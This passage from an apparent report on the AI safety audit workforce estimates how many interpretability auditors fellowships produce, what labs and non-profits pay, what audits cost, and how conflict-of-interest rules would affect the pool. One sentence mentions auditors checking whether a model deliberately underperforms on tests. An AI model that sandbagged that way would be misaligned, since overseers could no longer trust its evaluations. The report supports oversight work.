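ARENA taught 27, 29 and 26 people on its last three courses. Each participant spent about a week on interpretability, which is a start towards becoming an audit assistant.

MATS is much larger. It had trained 446 fellows over four years by the time it recruited for summer 2026. It made about 120 offers for that summer, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned web analysis of the programme's applications. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, and its first autumn cohort was due to finish on 4 December. With 120 people in every cohort, it would train 360 a year and match its previous total in about 15 months.

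The figure for all programmes comes from *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of what organisations have written about hiring. It is hard to check because it rests on Żurek's own research into fellowships, which was unpublished at the time. It is also three to four times the total technical AI safety staff in the September 2025 count, about 620 full-time equivalents, so even a fast-growing field could not hire most of these graduates within a year.

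Some graduates are counted more than once, since a person who takes ARENA and then MATS graduates from both. Of the 26 who finished ARENA's latest course, eight came from AI safety work or another fellowship. The number of different people is probably nearer 1,500.

### The share who work on interpretability

MATS groups its fellows into streams, each with one or more mentors and a shared research agenda. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, a page of the same unsigned analysis, sorts 34 of the summer 2026 streams by subject:

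| Subject | Streams | Applicants | Applicants ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 60 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 |
| Security | 2 | 142 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 178 | 4 |

The stream counts add up to 35 because one stream spans two subjects. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and only those near the top received offers, so fewer than 41 people may have joined an interpretability stream.

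Interpretability had 24% of the streams and about the same share of the rankings. The table leaves out Neel Nanda's stream, which selects its own fellows, and tracks without empirical research, such as policy. Allowing for both, it seems reasonable to guess that a fifth to a quarter of all MATS fellows work on interpretability. At 360 fellows a year, that would be 72 to 90 people.

The share of MATS fellows working on interpretability was probably higher a few years ago. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". It has since added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations, which lower the share further. But the number of interpretability fellows can still rise as their share falls. MATS trained about 110 fellows a year in its first four years, so even if half of them did interpretability, that was only about 55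 a year.

The evidence that labs are losing interest in interpretability is mixed. One ARENA participant questioned the course's emphasis on it because industry priorities were shifting, though more participants chose the interpretability week as their favourite than any other. Interpretability is not among the seven priority areas OpenAI names for its new safety fellowship, but the list is open-ended. Anthropic still includes it in the call for its 2026 fellowship.

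There is better evidence that the kind of interpretability fellows learn has changed. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* (2025), Nanda was fairly pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering a network. He preferred studying a model's high-level properties and using interpretability for practical tasks. He describes a similar shift by his whole team at Google DeepMind in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now tests its methods on measurable tasks related to safety problems in current models.

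This should make his fellows more useful as auditors, since an audit is a practical task that ends in a verdict. But it may also mean that fewer people learn reverse engineering, which an auditor is more likely to need when searching for an aim that nobody has guessed.

### Working in AI safety and working outside a lab

Programmes usually report how many of their graduates work in AI safety. That figure counts a graduate who joins a frontier lab's safety team as a success, even though outside bodies have lost a possible recruit. One respondent to a 2024 MATS alumni survey was about to pause a doctorate and join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic to work on model organisms. Someone who can build model organisms could also write the blind tests that outside auditors lack.

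Żurek cites MATS's figure that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. MATS now says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The newer figure may be lower only because it includes the 2025 fellows, who have had less time to find a job. Żurek doubts that other fellowships do better than 80% and expects short or remote ones to do worse.

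Neither percentage shows how many of these people have an employer. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Only 46% of the alumni replied, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to do so.

MATS also followed up the fellows who took its spring 2024 extension, who had more training than most. By December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a doctorate, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found employment. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding. One fellow co-founded Decode Research, one of the nine interpretability bodies in the 2025 count. These results are old and the group was small, but they show that graduates who stay outside the labs may not have a job in which they could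 audit models.

Nanda's own fellows have done better. Of the 50 or so he had mentored by August 2025, seven were doing interpretability at frontier labs and two more were leading teams at AISI. The seven are about 14% of the total, and the share working at labs in any role could be higher. The host of his 80,000 Hours interview added that several fellows were in important government or regulatory roles. Most of the 50 are still unaccounted for, and some were presumably still students.

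Fellowships run by a lab are more likely to lead to a job at that lab. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, a call for applicants, more than 40% of the programme's first cohort joined Anthropic full-time. The programme pays for training that outside bodies could not easily afford, but those bodies cannot count on hiring most of its graduates.

*Where do MATS alumni go?*, another page of the unsigned analysis, gives a much higher figure. It tabulates a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, and its column for frontier labs ranges from 50% to 100% across cohorts, with an average of about 81% when weighted by number of respondents. If this were right, very few MATS alumni would be available to an outside body.

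There are good reasons to disregard the frontier-lab column. The survey's 123 respondents were self-selected and, according to the page, mostly engaged and successful alumni. According to the page's summary, 50–80% or more work at AI safety non-profits or companies, with no mention of a majority at frontier labs. For the latest cohort, the table puts 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, which is possible only if nearly everyone counts as both. The column may reflect a coding error or record something broader than a current job.

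The page also says that more respondents credited MATS with connections than with better skills, but its table ranks skills first. The site names no author or publisher and is separate from MATS's own website, though it seems to draw on MATS's internal records. Its simple counts of streams and applicants are probably more reliable than its conclusions.

ARENA is clearer about its graduates, but it also doesn't separate the labs from other employers. When the latest course ended, six of the 26 participants had a full-time job in AI safety lined up, all from offers made before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them as a direct result of attending. Eight were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later, and one planned to enter a related field. ARENA may well have made these people better at their future jobs, but the figures were collected too early to show whether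 it helped them get hired.

### Too few people to supervise

Employers have plenty of junior applicants but still struggle to hire. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, non-profits, companies, think tanks and government bodies. They said the main bottleneck for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others.

A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so an organisation short of senior people is reluctant to hire anyone who needs much supervision. Juniors then have fewer places to gain the experience they would need to supervise others. Money alone doesn't solve this, because a new grant can pay for a junior post without creating anyone to supervise it.

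When hiring, employers put most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's opinion, ahead of publications and interviews. Fellowships are useful to them partly because a mentor watches each fellow for several months. But some employers said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

Many interviewees expected automation to make things harder for juniors. Senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept bad designs that someone has to rewrite later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people who can choose good problems and check AI-written work.

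The same could happen in auditing. Investigator agents can already do most of an audit assistant's work, so an organisation that considers only this year's costs will hire few assistants. But people learn to run audits by assisting on them. If no one hires assistants, there will eventually be fewer competent auditors, so it may be worth paying for some junior posts as training even when an agent could do the work more cheaply.

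MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also trains junior researchers and asked for donations in the same post, so it has some interest in how people see the problem. Some employers did not fit the pattern, including large organisations that had enough supervisors but could not get permission to add staff. MATS had not formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up. Żurek reaches much the same conclusion about senior researchers but relies heavily on MATS's interviews, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from an independent source.

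MATS works around the shortage by using mentors from other organisations. Each cohort places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, and the winter 2027 mentors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs are therefore training some of the people who might later audit them. Outside bodies benefit from this, but a fellow with a mentor at a lab also gets a contact and a reference there, which probably makes the fellow more likely to work there next.

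Without the labs' help, outside capacity to mentor trainees would be small. The central estimate is that about 15 senior auditors work outside both the labs and the two busiest interpretability organisations. If each could spare one month a year from their main job and spent it mentoring two pairs of trainees, together they could supervise 60 people at a time, but they would have to give up leading outside audits. Research managers could take over some of the planning and day-to-day support. Żurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, though good research managers are also hard to find.

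### The applicants turned away

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 600 of them went on to apply to particular streams through its main empirical track. MATS made 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. Pivotal Research, a smaller programme with 129 alumni over seven cohorts, accepts about 3% of its applicants, and Żurek found that many other fellowships accept an even smaller share. People often apply to several programmes, so fewer people are turned away in total than the rejection figures suggest.

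Some rejected applicants are probably as good as the people who got in. In *MATS fellow selection*, information from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Mentors rated only the fellows they accepted, who were presumably more alike than the whole applicant pool, so these results understate how well applications predict performance. They still suggest that the order of candidates near the cut-off is partly luck.

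Interpretability streams are particularly selective. They ranked 6.8% of their applicants, compared with 8.6% for dangerous capabilities and 9.4% for control and oversight. Applicants' mathematics scores seemed to matter most. That emphasis may be sensible when choosing researchers to develop new methods, but an organisation recruiting trainee auditors could put more weight on how candidates deal with a false lead.

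It could start with the 24 or so people in each round who complete Nanda's online phase but don't get one of his eight places. In one round, he helped eight to ten of them turn their projects into papers, and five found another mentor at MATS. That would leave perhaps ten people a round who have done a two-week interpretability project and may be available.

Żurek suggests that programmes refer strong rejected candidates to one another, with the candidates' permission. An audit body could ask to be included. This would make recruitment cheaper but would not relieve the shortage of supervisors, because recruits would still need someone to train them.

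### A yearly model

The number of outside practitioners next year, N₁, depends on how many there are now, how many leave, and how many graduates join them:

N₁ = N₀ × (1 − l) + G × i × s

Here N₀ is the present number, l is the share who leave during the year, and G is the number of different people who graduate from fellowships. i is the share of those graduates trained in interpretability, and s is the share of that group who go on to do interpretability outside a frontier lab. Leavers include people who join a lab or change subject.

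| | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners now (N₀) | 215 | 215 | 215 | Central estimate for late 2026 |
| Share who leave (l) | 25% | 15% | 10% | Guess |
| Graduates (G) | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | Żurek's estimate, with a guess at repeat graduates |
| Trained in interpretability (i) | 8% | 15% | 25% | Guess, based loosely on MATS |
| Continue outside the labs (s) | 15% | 25% | 40% | Guess |
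| Leavers | 54 | 32 | 22 | Calculated |
| Joiners | 12 | 56 | 250 | Calculated |
| **Practitioners next year (N₁)** | **173** | **239** | **443** | Calculated |

The central value of i is lower than MATS's fifth to a quarter because it assumes that other programmes do less interpretability. The central value of s is 25%. It assumes that 75% of these graduates stay in AI safety, as at MATS, that half of those who stay continue with interpretability, and that two-thirds of that half work outside the labs. The 75% may be too high for less selective programmes, and the other two fractions are guesses.

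In the central case, the number of practitioners grows by 11% in a year. If the number of joiners and the leaving rate stayed the same, there would be about 300 practitioners after five years. Growth would slow over that time because a larger group loses more people each year. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, as it has explored doing, the supply outside frontier labs would lose about 25 practitioners, slightly more than the central case adds in a year.

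The high case is hard to believe. It would add 250 newcomers in a year, more than doubling the number of practitioners, and employers who can't supervise their current juniors would be unlikely to take on so many. The low case is easier to imagine, since it needs only a modest rise in lab hiring and a further move away from interpretability. With the other central values unchanged, a fall in s from 25% to 14% would be enough to stop growth.

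Most new practitioners cannot audit competently straight away. If 35% of the 56 joiners eventually become competent, the same share as among existing practitioners, they would add about 20 auditors, most of whom would first need another year or so of supervised work. If 15% of the present 75 competent auditors leave each year, a loss of about 11, the net gain would be about nine. But labs are likely to recruit the best people first, so the loss could be higher. If 25% leave each year, the net gain would be about one.

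The supply of senior auditors will respond even more slowly. If 15% leave each year, the estimated 19 would lose about three annually. Training a replacement takes three to five years, so the people ready in 2027 mostly started between 2022 and 2024, when the programmes were much smaller. The large 2026 intake can't produce many senior auditors before 2029, and until then it will add more trainees than supervisors.

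## Whether outside bodies can hire and keep them

Outside bodies can hire competent auditors, but usually at salaries that a small organisation would struggle to pay. Well-funded American non-profits advertise base salaries that overlap with the labs'. AISI pays much less but still attracts former lab staff. A small American campaign group would have to raise about $940,000 to employ one competent auditor for two years at a non-profit salary, or about $1.3 million to match a lab's salary but not its equity.

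### Advertised pay in 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic advertised a post in San Francisco, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, with a base salary of $315,000–560,000 plus equity (shares in the company or rights to them). By June, it was advertising the post at $350,000–850,000. The bottom had risen by 11% and the top by 52%, so the company was probably competing hardest for experienced people.

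Google DeepMind's base pay looks much lower. The top of the range in its *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind* is below the bottom of Anthropic's. But that range excludes a bonus and equity, and staff can sell shares in Google's parent company as soon as they have earned them. An interpretability post that Google DeepMind advertised in March 2025 paid up to $300,000, also excluding bonus and equity.

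Non-profits have no shares to offer, so they have to compete on salary. Transluce's *Research Engineer* describes a role that involves training AI assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, with pay starting at $250,000. Pay for another Transluce job, for an engineer who would work directly with policymakers and civil society groups, starts at $310,000.

METR, a non-profit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, hires mainly for other kinds of evaluation but probably competes for many of the same people. It offered research scientists $158,000–365,000 in 2024. By March 2026, it was offering researchers $250,000–450,000, and "much higher" pay for exceptional ones. A job board's June copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff* listing gives an even higher range. The posts were not identical, but the low end of the pay range seems to have risen by more than half in two years.

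London allows a fairer comparison between a company and a public body, because the employers share a city and a currency. AISI expects to pay £85,000–95,000 for a post in its Model Transparency team, or up to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate. It also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, which is worth about £12,800 a year because base salary is only about half of the total. Goodfire, an interpretability company, pays at least £150,000 for a post in its London office, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's listing *Research Scientist*. AISI therefore risks losing people to an interpretability company as well as to the labs.

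Pay at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a rough guide to university pay. The institute's posts listed below are in security research and last two years. Goodfire asks for at least two years' relevant experience for its *Research Scientist* post in San Francisco.

| Employer and post | Date in 2026 | Salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interpretability scientist | June | $350,000–850,000 | Extra, according to the earlier advert |
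| Google DeepMind, research scientist | Undated | $147,000–211,000 | Extra, plus bonus |
| Goodfire, research scientist, San Francisco | April | $200,000–400,000 | Extra |
| Goodfire, research scientist, London | August | £150,000–300,000 | Not stated |
| Transluce, interpretability engineer | June | $250,000–500,000 | None |
| METR, technical staff | June | $286,000–503,000 | None |
| AISI, Model Transparency | June | £85,000–95,000 | None |
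| The Alan Turing Institute, team lead | June | £70,179–85,000 | None |
| The Alan Turing Institute, researcher | June | £45,505–51,465 | None |

Campaign and consumer organisations are missing from the table because they don't normally employ interpretability researchers. A group that wanted to hire one would have no pay scale for the post and would have to compete with the employers in the table.

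Advertised salary ranges are wide and don't show what people earn. American charities report the pay of their best-paid staff in their tax filings, so a funder can check whether a non-profit has to pay as much as it claims. The filings usually appear a year or more late, which is a serious drawback when pay is rising this fast.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

For some lab staff, shares may be worth more than salary. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out the company's plan to list on the stock market. The plan includes a class of employee stock that carries votes on a few matters but has no economic value. Staff receive separate equity as pay, which has had a market price since the listing.

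Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), they opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed that Friday at $88.30. An employee's shares would have lost about a fifth of their opening value by then.

Few employees could have sold shares at the peak price. Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after listing when they can't sell, and MarketWatch reported that Anthropic's insiders still had billions of shares locked up. Existing shareholders supplied only 2.4% of the shares in the offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that an amended filing gave later dates when more of the restricted shares might become eligible for resale.

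Share prices can fall a long way before such dates. The AI chipmaker Cerebras listed about six months before Anthropic. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that Cerebras's shares had dropped sharply even before technology stocks sold off after the November elections, which was bad news for employees who had kept theirs.

Once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares, some will be able to afford a lower-paid job outside, or to live on savings while they start an organisation. Others will stay because they would forfeit shares they have not yet earned. A lower share price weakens that reason to stay, but it also leaves people with less to live on or give away. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger, so outside bodies should not count on a wave of departures when they plan their hiring.

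Donations could help sooner. In September 2025, Anthropic's job advert *Research Engineer, Interpretability* listed a three-to-one match on donations of equity, up to half of an employee's grant. Under those terms, which may have changed since, if an employee gave $235,000 in shares to an eligible charity, the charity would have received $940,000, enough to employ an auditor for two years on the estimate below. But three-quarters of the money would have come from Anthropic, which would be awkward if the auditor then examined Anthropic's models.

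### The cost of one auditor for two years

A small American campaign group might offer a competent auditor $300,000 a year. That is a fifth of the way up Transluce's pay range and near the bottom of METR's. A fifth of the way up Anthropic's range is $450,000.

The estimate below adds 20% for payroll taxes and benefits. It allows $60,000 a year for computing, including AI agents, which is about a third of the maximum rate MATS provides for its fellows' computing. It allows another $50,000 a year for recruitment, office space and administration. These allowances are assumptions, and a group with free office space or donated computing could reduce them.

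| Cost over two years | Non-profit salary | Lab-matching salary |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Computing | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Recruitment, office and administration | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$940,000** | **$1,300,000** |
| Per year | $470,000 | $650,000 |

The budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) gives a rough check on the $470,000 figure above. AVERI is a think tank founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, to promote independent audits of AI companies. It sought $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). That is about $464,000 per staff-year for all costs, very close to the earlier figure.

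The match is partly coincidence. AVERI does not carry out audits itself, so it probably needs less computing power, and many of its staff presumably lack the skills that a lab would pay $450,000 for. Still, the comparison suggests that $470,000 is a realistic budget for a specialist non-profit.

Matching a lab's salary adds 38% to the total, and a non-profit would also have to replace the shares a lab offers with cash. Every $100,000 a year of extra pay adds $240,000 over two years. If the shares were worth as much as the salary, a full match would cost about $2.4 million. Few small groups could raise that for one person, and a donor might reasonably prefer to pay for two auditors at the non-profit rate.

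The post could cost much less in Britain. A group that paid £90,000, in the middle of AISI's expected range, would need about £385,000 (about $500,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound) for two years if its other costs were the same. But it would have to find someone willing to accept AISI's salary without AISI's pension, colleagues, or access to unreleased models.

A lone competent auditor would also have nobody in the organisation able to check the work. Goodfire's *Research Lead, Training* (2026) gives a salary of $400,000–600,000, which suggests what a senior reviewer would cost. At that salary, two weeks of review a year would add about $40,000 over two years, and probably more at a consultant's rates.

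Auditing the shopping assistant would take at most 130 hours, about 4% of one person's working time over two years, so the consumer group should not create a two-year post just for that. A permanent auditor makes sense only for an organisation that regularly has models to examine.

An outside body may take longer to raise the money for a hire than to find the person. When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million, or 58% of its funding target, despite having a well-known founder and several established funders. A group with neither might have only the first year's salary in hand when it makes an offer, and a candidate with a secure job could reasonably refuse.

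### Why people leave and why they stay

The available evidence on individual moves is anecdotal and mostly concerns senior people. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI, where he became chief scientist. He argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. He took the job even though he expected to give up technical safety research to advise on policy.

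In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) says he was wrong to assume that most of the safety work worth doing needed a lab's models and scale. He now thinks that labs' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers have far more scope than he had realised. But he still considers labs the easiest place for work that needs full white-box access to the most capable models. Auditors who want to study the internals of those models may therefore have a good professional reason to join a lab, whatever the salary, while those who audit open-weight models have much less need to.

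Irving has since decided to leave AISI for family reasons. He plans to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit for alignment research, so AISI is losing a very senior person, though not to a lab. UK AISI's *Careers* lists both Irving and Yarin Gal, once a research director, as former staff, but gives no reason for Gal's departure. With only about 20 senior auditors outside the labs, one person's family circumstances can matter as much to an employer as the difference in pay.

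Both of Irving's essays encourage readers to apply to AISI, and he will continue to advise it, so he has reason to describe it favourably. AISI's job advert offers his account some support, since it mentions technical staff who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it does not say how many there are or whether they took a pay cut.

Brundage also left a lab, after seven years at OpenAI. He told Kahn that the companies were working out the norms for safety testing on their own and that nobody was forcing them to use outside experts. His case shows that some people leave labs because they want independent scrutiny, but he is a policy expert, so it is weak evidence about interpretability researchers.

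People also move to the labs. Kahn writes that the companies often lure away people with the mix of technical and governance knowledge that auditing requires, though he gives no names or figures. The number of fellows who have joined labs, described in the previous section, is firmer evidence of this movement. Neither source gives the rate at which experienced auditors leave outside bodies, so the 15% a year assumed earlier remains a guess.

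Job adverts at least show what employers think will attract people. AISI offers access to several companies' models before release, freedom from product pressure, and opportunities to publish. Its researchers can also compare reasoning traces from more than one lab, which employees of a single lab could rarely do. Someone who wants to know whether a finding holds across companies might accept a much lower salary for that opportunity.

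Visa rules may give some non-profits an advantage. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, has an annual cap, and companies normally have to enter a lottery for places. Non-profit research organisations can be exempt from the cap, and METR expects to be able to sponsor visas on this basis. A foreign researcher who loses the lottery could therefore still work at METR, but would normally have to win a place before moving to a lab. This should help METR keep people, although some may stay only because they can't move to a lab. A campaign group that does little research might not qualify for the exemption.

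UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but security checks narrow the choice. AISI says in its Model Transparency advert that it strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. A candidate arriving from abroad might do better to apply to Goodfire's London office, unless AISI makes an exception.

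Job security helps some outside employers recruit, but not others. A two-year post at the Turing Institute ends on a known date. A non-profit's post may depend on the next grant, so someone with a family or a mortgage might prefer a lab even if the salaries were equal.

### Competing with the labs

Lab salaries have not made outside hiring hopeless, since the main outside employers are still growing. In September 2026, Transluce planned to grow from 20 employees to more than 40 within 12 months and was looking for its first full-time manager of hiring and staff. It may miss that target, and may be growing more slowly than its earlier adverts suggested, but it had added people without offering equity. Goodfire had 25 open posts in July and had raised $209 million in total, so it can probably afford to keep recruiting.

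UK AISI had no open technical posts in late November. It may have filled them all or had no budget for more. Either way, qualified people had no technical post to apply for, which is a different problem from losing candidates to the labs.

MATS rejects many applicants who want to enter the field. Nearly all of them would be assistants or trainees, so they are good evidence that an outside body can fill a junior post for much less than $300,000, but not that it can hire someone to run an audit next month.

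AISI's advert is probably the best guide for hiring competent auditors. The research scientists it describes would design experiments, find flaws in safety claims and supervise AI agents, all of which an auditor has to do. Experience with interpretability is useful but not essential, so AISI seems willing to let some recruits learn it on the job. Transluce wants people who can design new model architectures and train systems to work with models of up to a trillion parameters. A campaign group auditing small open-weight products needs neither skill, and might find a suitable person for less than $300,000, particularly outside San Francisco.

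Lab pay is a much bigger obstacle for senior auditors. AISI's highest advertised salary is £145,000, about $190,000, which is less than Goodfire's starting pay for a research scientist in San Francisco. People like Irving sometimes accept lower pay for the sake of the work, but an organisation that needs several such people can't rely on finding them. Even an employer paying twice as much would mostly hire senior auditors away from other outside bodies or the labs, because new ones take three to five years to train.

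Training a junior recruit avoids some of this competition, but only for a while. A trainee who passes the final trial could ask other employers for about four times the year's stipend of $77,000. If half of the trainees passed and half of those stayed, the organisation would have to train four people for each auditor it kept. Their stipends alone would cost about $308,000, slightly more than a year's salary for an auditor hired directly. If three-quarters of those who passed stayed, that would fall to about $205,000, so the organisation should budget for a large pay rise before the training year ends.

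## Ways to staff an audit when experts are scarce

An organisation that can't employ a full team has six main options. It can hire a senior auditor to lead assistants for a few weeks, contract a specialist non-profit or company, work with a university, share an auditor with other organisations, take the case to a public institute, or recruit volunteers. For a small open-weight model, the best choice is probably a mixture of a paid part-time lead, a senior reviewer, an assistant, AI agents and a few volunteers. This would cost the consumer group with the shopping assistant about $94,000.

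### The price of auditing a whole company

Published estimates are much higher, but they cover a much bigger job. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length | Access to models | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mainly answers | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Some internals | $1 million or more |
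| 3, high | Several years | Full white-box access and training data | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | As level 3, with checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors first work with a model's internals at level 2, where they might use them to investigate whether the model deliberately underperforms on tests. Comprehensive interpretability research begins only at level 3, which Brundage and colleagues thought might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. A client who buys the cheapest audit can therefore expect little or no interpretability work.

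Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. The estimates also cover work unrelated to a model's internals, such as interviewing staff and checking whether the company follows its own safety policies. The paper focuses on closed models and does not directly address open-weight ones.

The consumer group's audit doesn't fit any of the four levels. The group has the weights, which a company would normally share only at level 3, but it lacks the internal documents and interviews available even at level 1. It also doesn't need to negotiate access or work in a secure room, so the job is much smaller.

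### Six arrangements compared

The costs below are estimates for one audit of about that size, without a blind test of the team. The figures for specialists and universities are guesses.

| Arrangement | Cost | Time to start | Independence | Continuity | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior auditor with assistants | $65,000 | Weeks or months | Good if the senior has no ties | Poor | Nobody can check the senior's judgement |
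| Specialist non-profit or company | $100,000–200,000 | Months | Depends on its clients and funders | Good | Larger clients come first |
| University partnership | $30,000–60,000 | A term or more | Good, apart from lab funding and job offers | Poor, as students leave | The audit becomes a research project |
| Shared pool | $50,000–80,000 | Weeks, once it exists | Good if no member controls the verdict | Good while members pay | Demand is too low or comes all at once |
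| Public institute | Free to the complainant | Unpredictable | Strong towards companies, weaker towards government | Good | The case is not a priority |
| Volunteers | Under $10,000 | Days | Hard to check | Poor | A false finding, or no finding |

A senior auditor is the most flexible choice, but very few are available. If the estimated 15 who might be free each worked one month a year, they could lead about 15 small audits a year. Adding assistants won't allow many more audits, because AI agents now do much of the assistants' work.

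A specialist organisation can replace a person who leaves halfway through an audit, and its staff can check each other's work. But these organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at about 21–50 staff and Apollo Research at 15–20, so a large contract with a lab could occupy much of either. A small client should therefore ask for a named lead and a delivery date in the contract. AVERI might eventually be another option. Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*, though auditing is not AVERI's main purpose.

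Universities have the largest group of people who could learn the work quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving extra training to students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who would gain income and experience from auditing. The client and the university should set a deadline for the verdict and keep any new research separate, or a researcher may spend months improving a method that was already good enough.

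A shared pool is only economical if its members keep it busy. One full-time competent auditor costs about $470,000 a year, including computing and overheads. If training and administration take 30% of roughly 1,650 working hours, the auditor has time for about nine audits of 130 hours each, at $52,000 an audit. With only six audits a year, the cost rises to $78,000 an audit. Members would also need a rule for deciding whose audit comes first. The advantage of a pool is that it can reuse its test models and tools, and build a record of how often its verdicts were right.

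Public institutes have more staff than any of the non-profits. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. A consumer group can't decide what those staff work on, but it could improve its chances of getting their help by first running simple tests of the model's answers, so that it can report a clear anomaly instead of a suspicion.

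### Independence rules in a small field

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have no direct financial stake in the company they audit and not to depend heavily on one client's fees. They also want cooling-off periods, so that people must wait a minimum time between working for a company and auditing it, in either order. Payment should not depend on the audit's result, and they would prefer that companies not pay their own auditors at all. The money could come from insurers or an industry levy instead.

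Strict independence rules would shrink an already small pool of auditors. Many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies, and some of the best-qualified auditors will have left a lab recently. The limit on fees is also difficult to meet. Other professions often limit the fees from any one client to 10% or 15% of a firm's income, so a firm whose clients all pay the same would need at least ten of them to meet the 10% limit. There may not be ten frontier developers that want audits, though a firm could make up the number with clients for other work.

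Loose conflict-of-interest rules could let auditors hold a financial stake in the lab they audit. A former employee with $1 million in a lab's shares would lose $50,000 if a critical report lowered the share price by 5%.

As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would ban the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the audited company and require everyone else to disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a specific technical task but could not lead the audit.

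Conflict-of-interest rules preserve most of the supply of auditors if they only stop people from leading audits of companies they have ties to. Suppose that five of the 15 available senior auditors have ties to a frontier lab, spread roughly evenly across three labs. A ban on anyone with ties to any lab would leave ten. The narrower rule would leave about 13 who could lead an audit of any one of those labs, and the other two could still help.

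The compromise is weaker at preventing a biased verdict. In an interpretability audit, the specialist who decides what a feature means may in effect decide the outcome, and a lead from an accounting firm would struggle to notice a generous interpretation. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead could be a front for a subcontractor, but reply that this could happen under any rules and suggest that leads sign their findings. Signing makes leads responsible for the work without giving them the expertise to check it.

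Two inexpensive precautions would help. The lead could give the conflicted specialist results from the company's model and a comparison model without saying which is which. An auditor with no ties to the company could then repeat the main intervention, which might take 10 to 20 hours on a small audit. The compromise seems reasonable with both precautions, but without them a client should not rely on a favourable finding that depends on one shareholder's judgement.

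Selling the shares would remove the conflict, but Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private companies can't easily sell at short notice. A client could allow time for a sale before the audit starts.

Non-profits can have less visible ties to AI companies. The Decoder reported that AVERI's funding came partly from AI company employees. Brundage says these employees want more accountability. Such gifts don't give a company the same influence as a contract, but a client should still ask about them.

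Illinois has put some of these principles into law. In July 2026, it became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts in January 2028. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), it covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

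The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, which must list everyone involved and their conflicts of interest. The audit clause sets no cooling-off period. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire in 2028, the rule would presumably stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire for this audit, despite Goodfire's expertise.

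The law requires auditors to check whether a developer complies with it, but does not specifically require interpretability. An audit firm can demonstrate competence partly through experience contracting with frontier-safety experts. Accounting or law firms might therefore win audit contracts and subcontract the technical questions to the same few specialists, who would then have less time for small clients.

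### What volunteers have achieved

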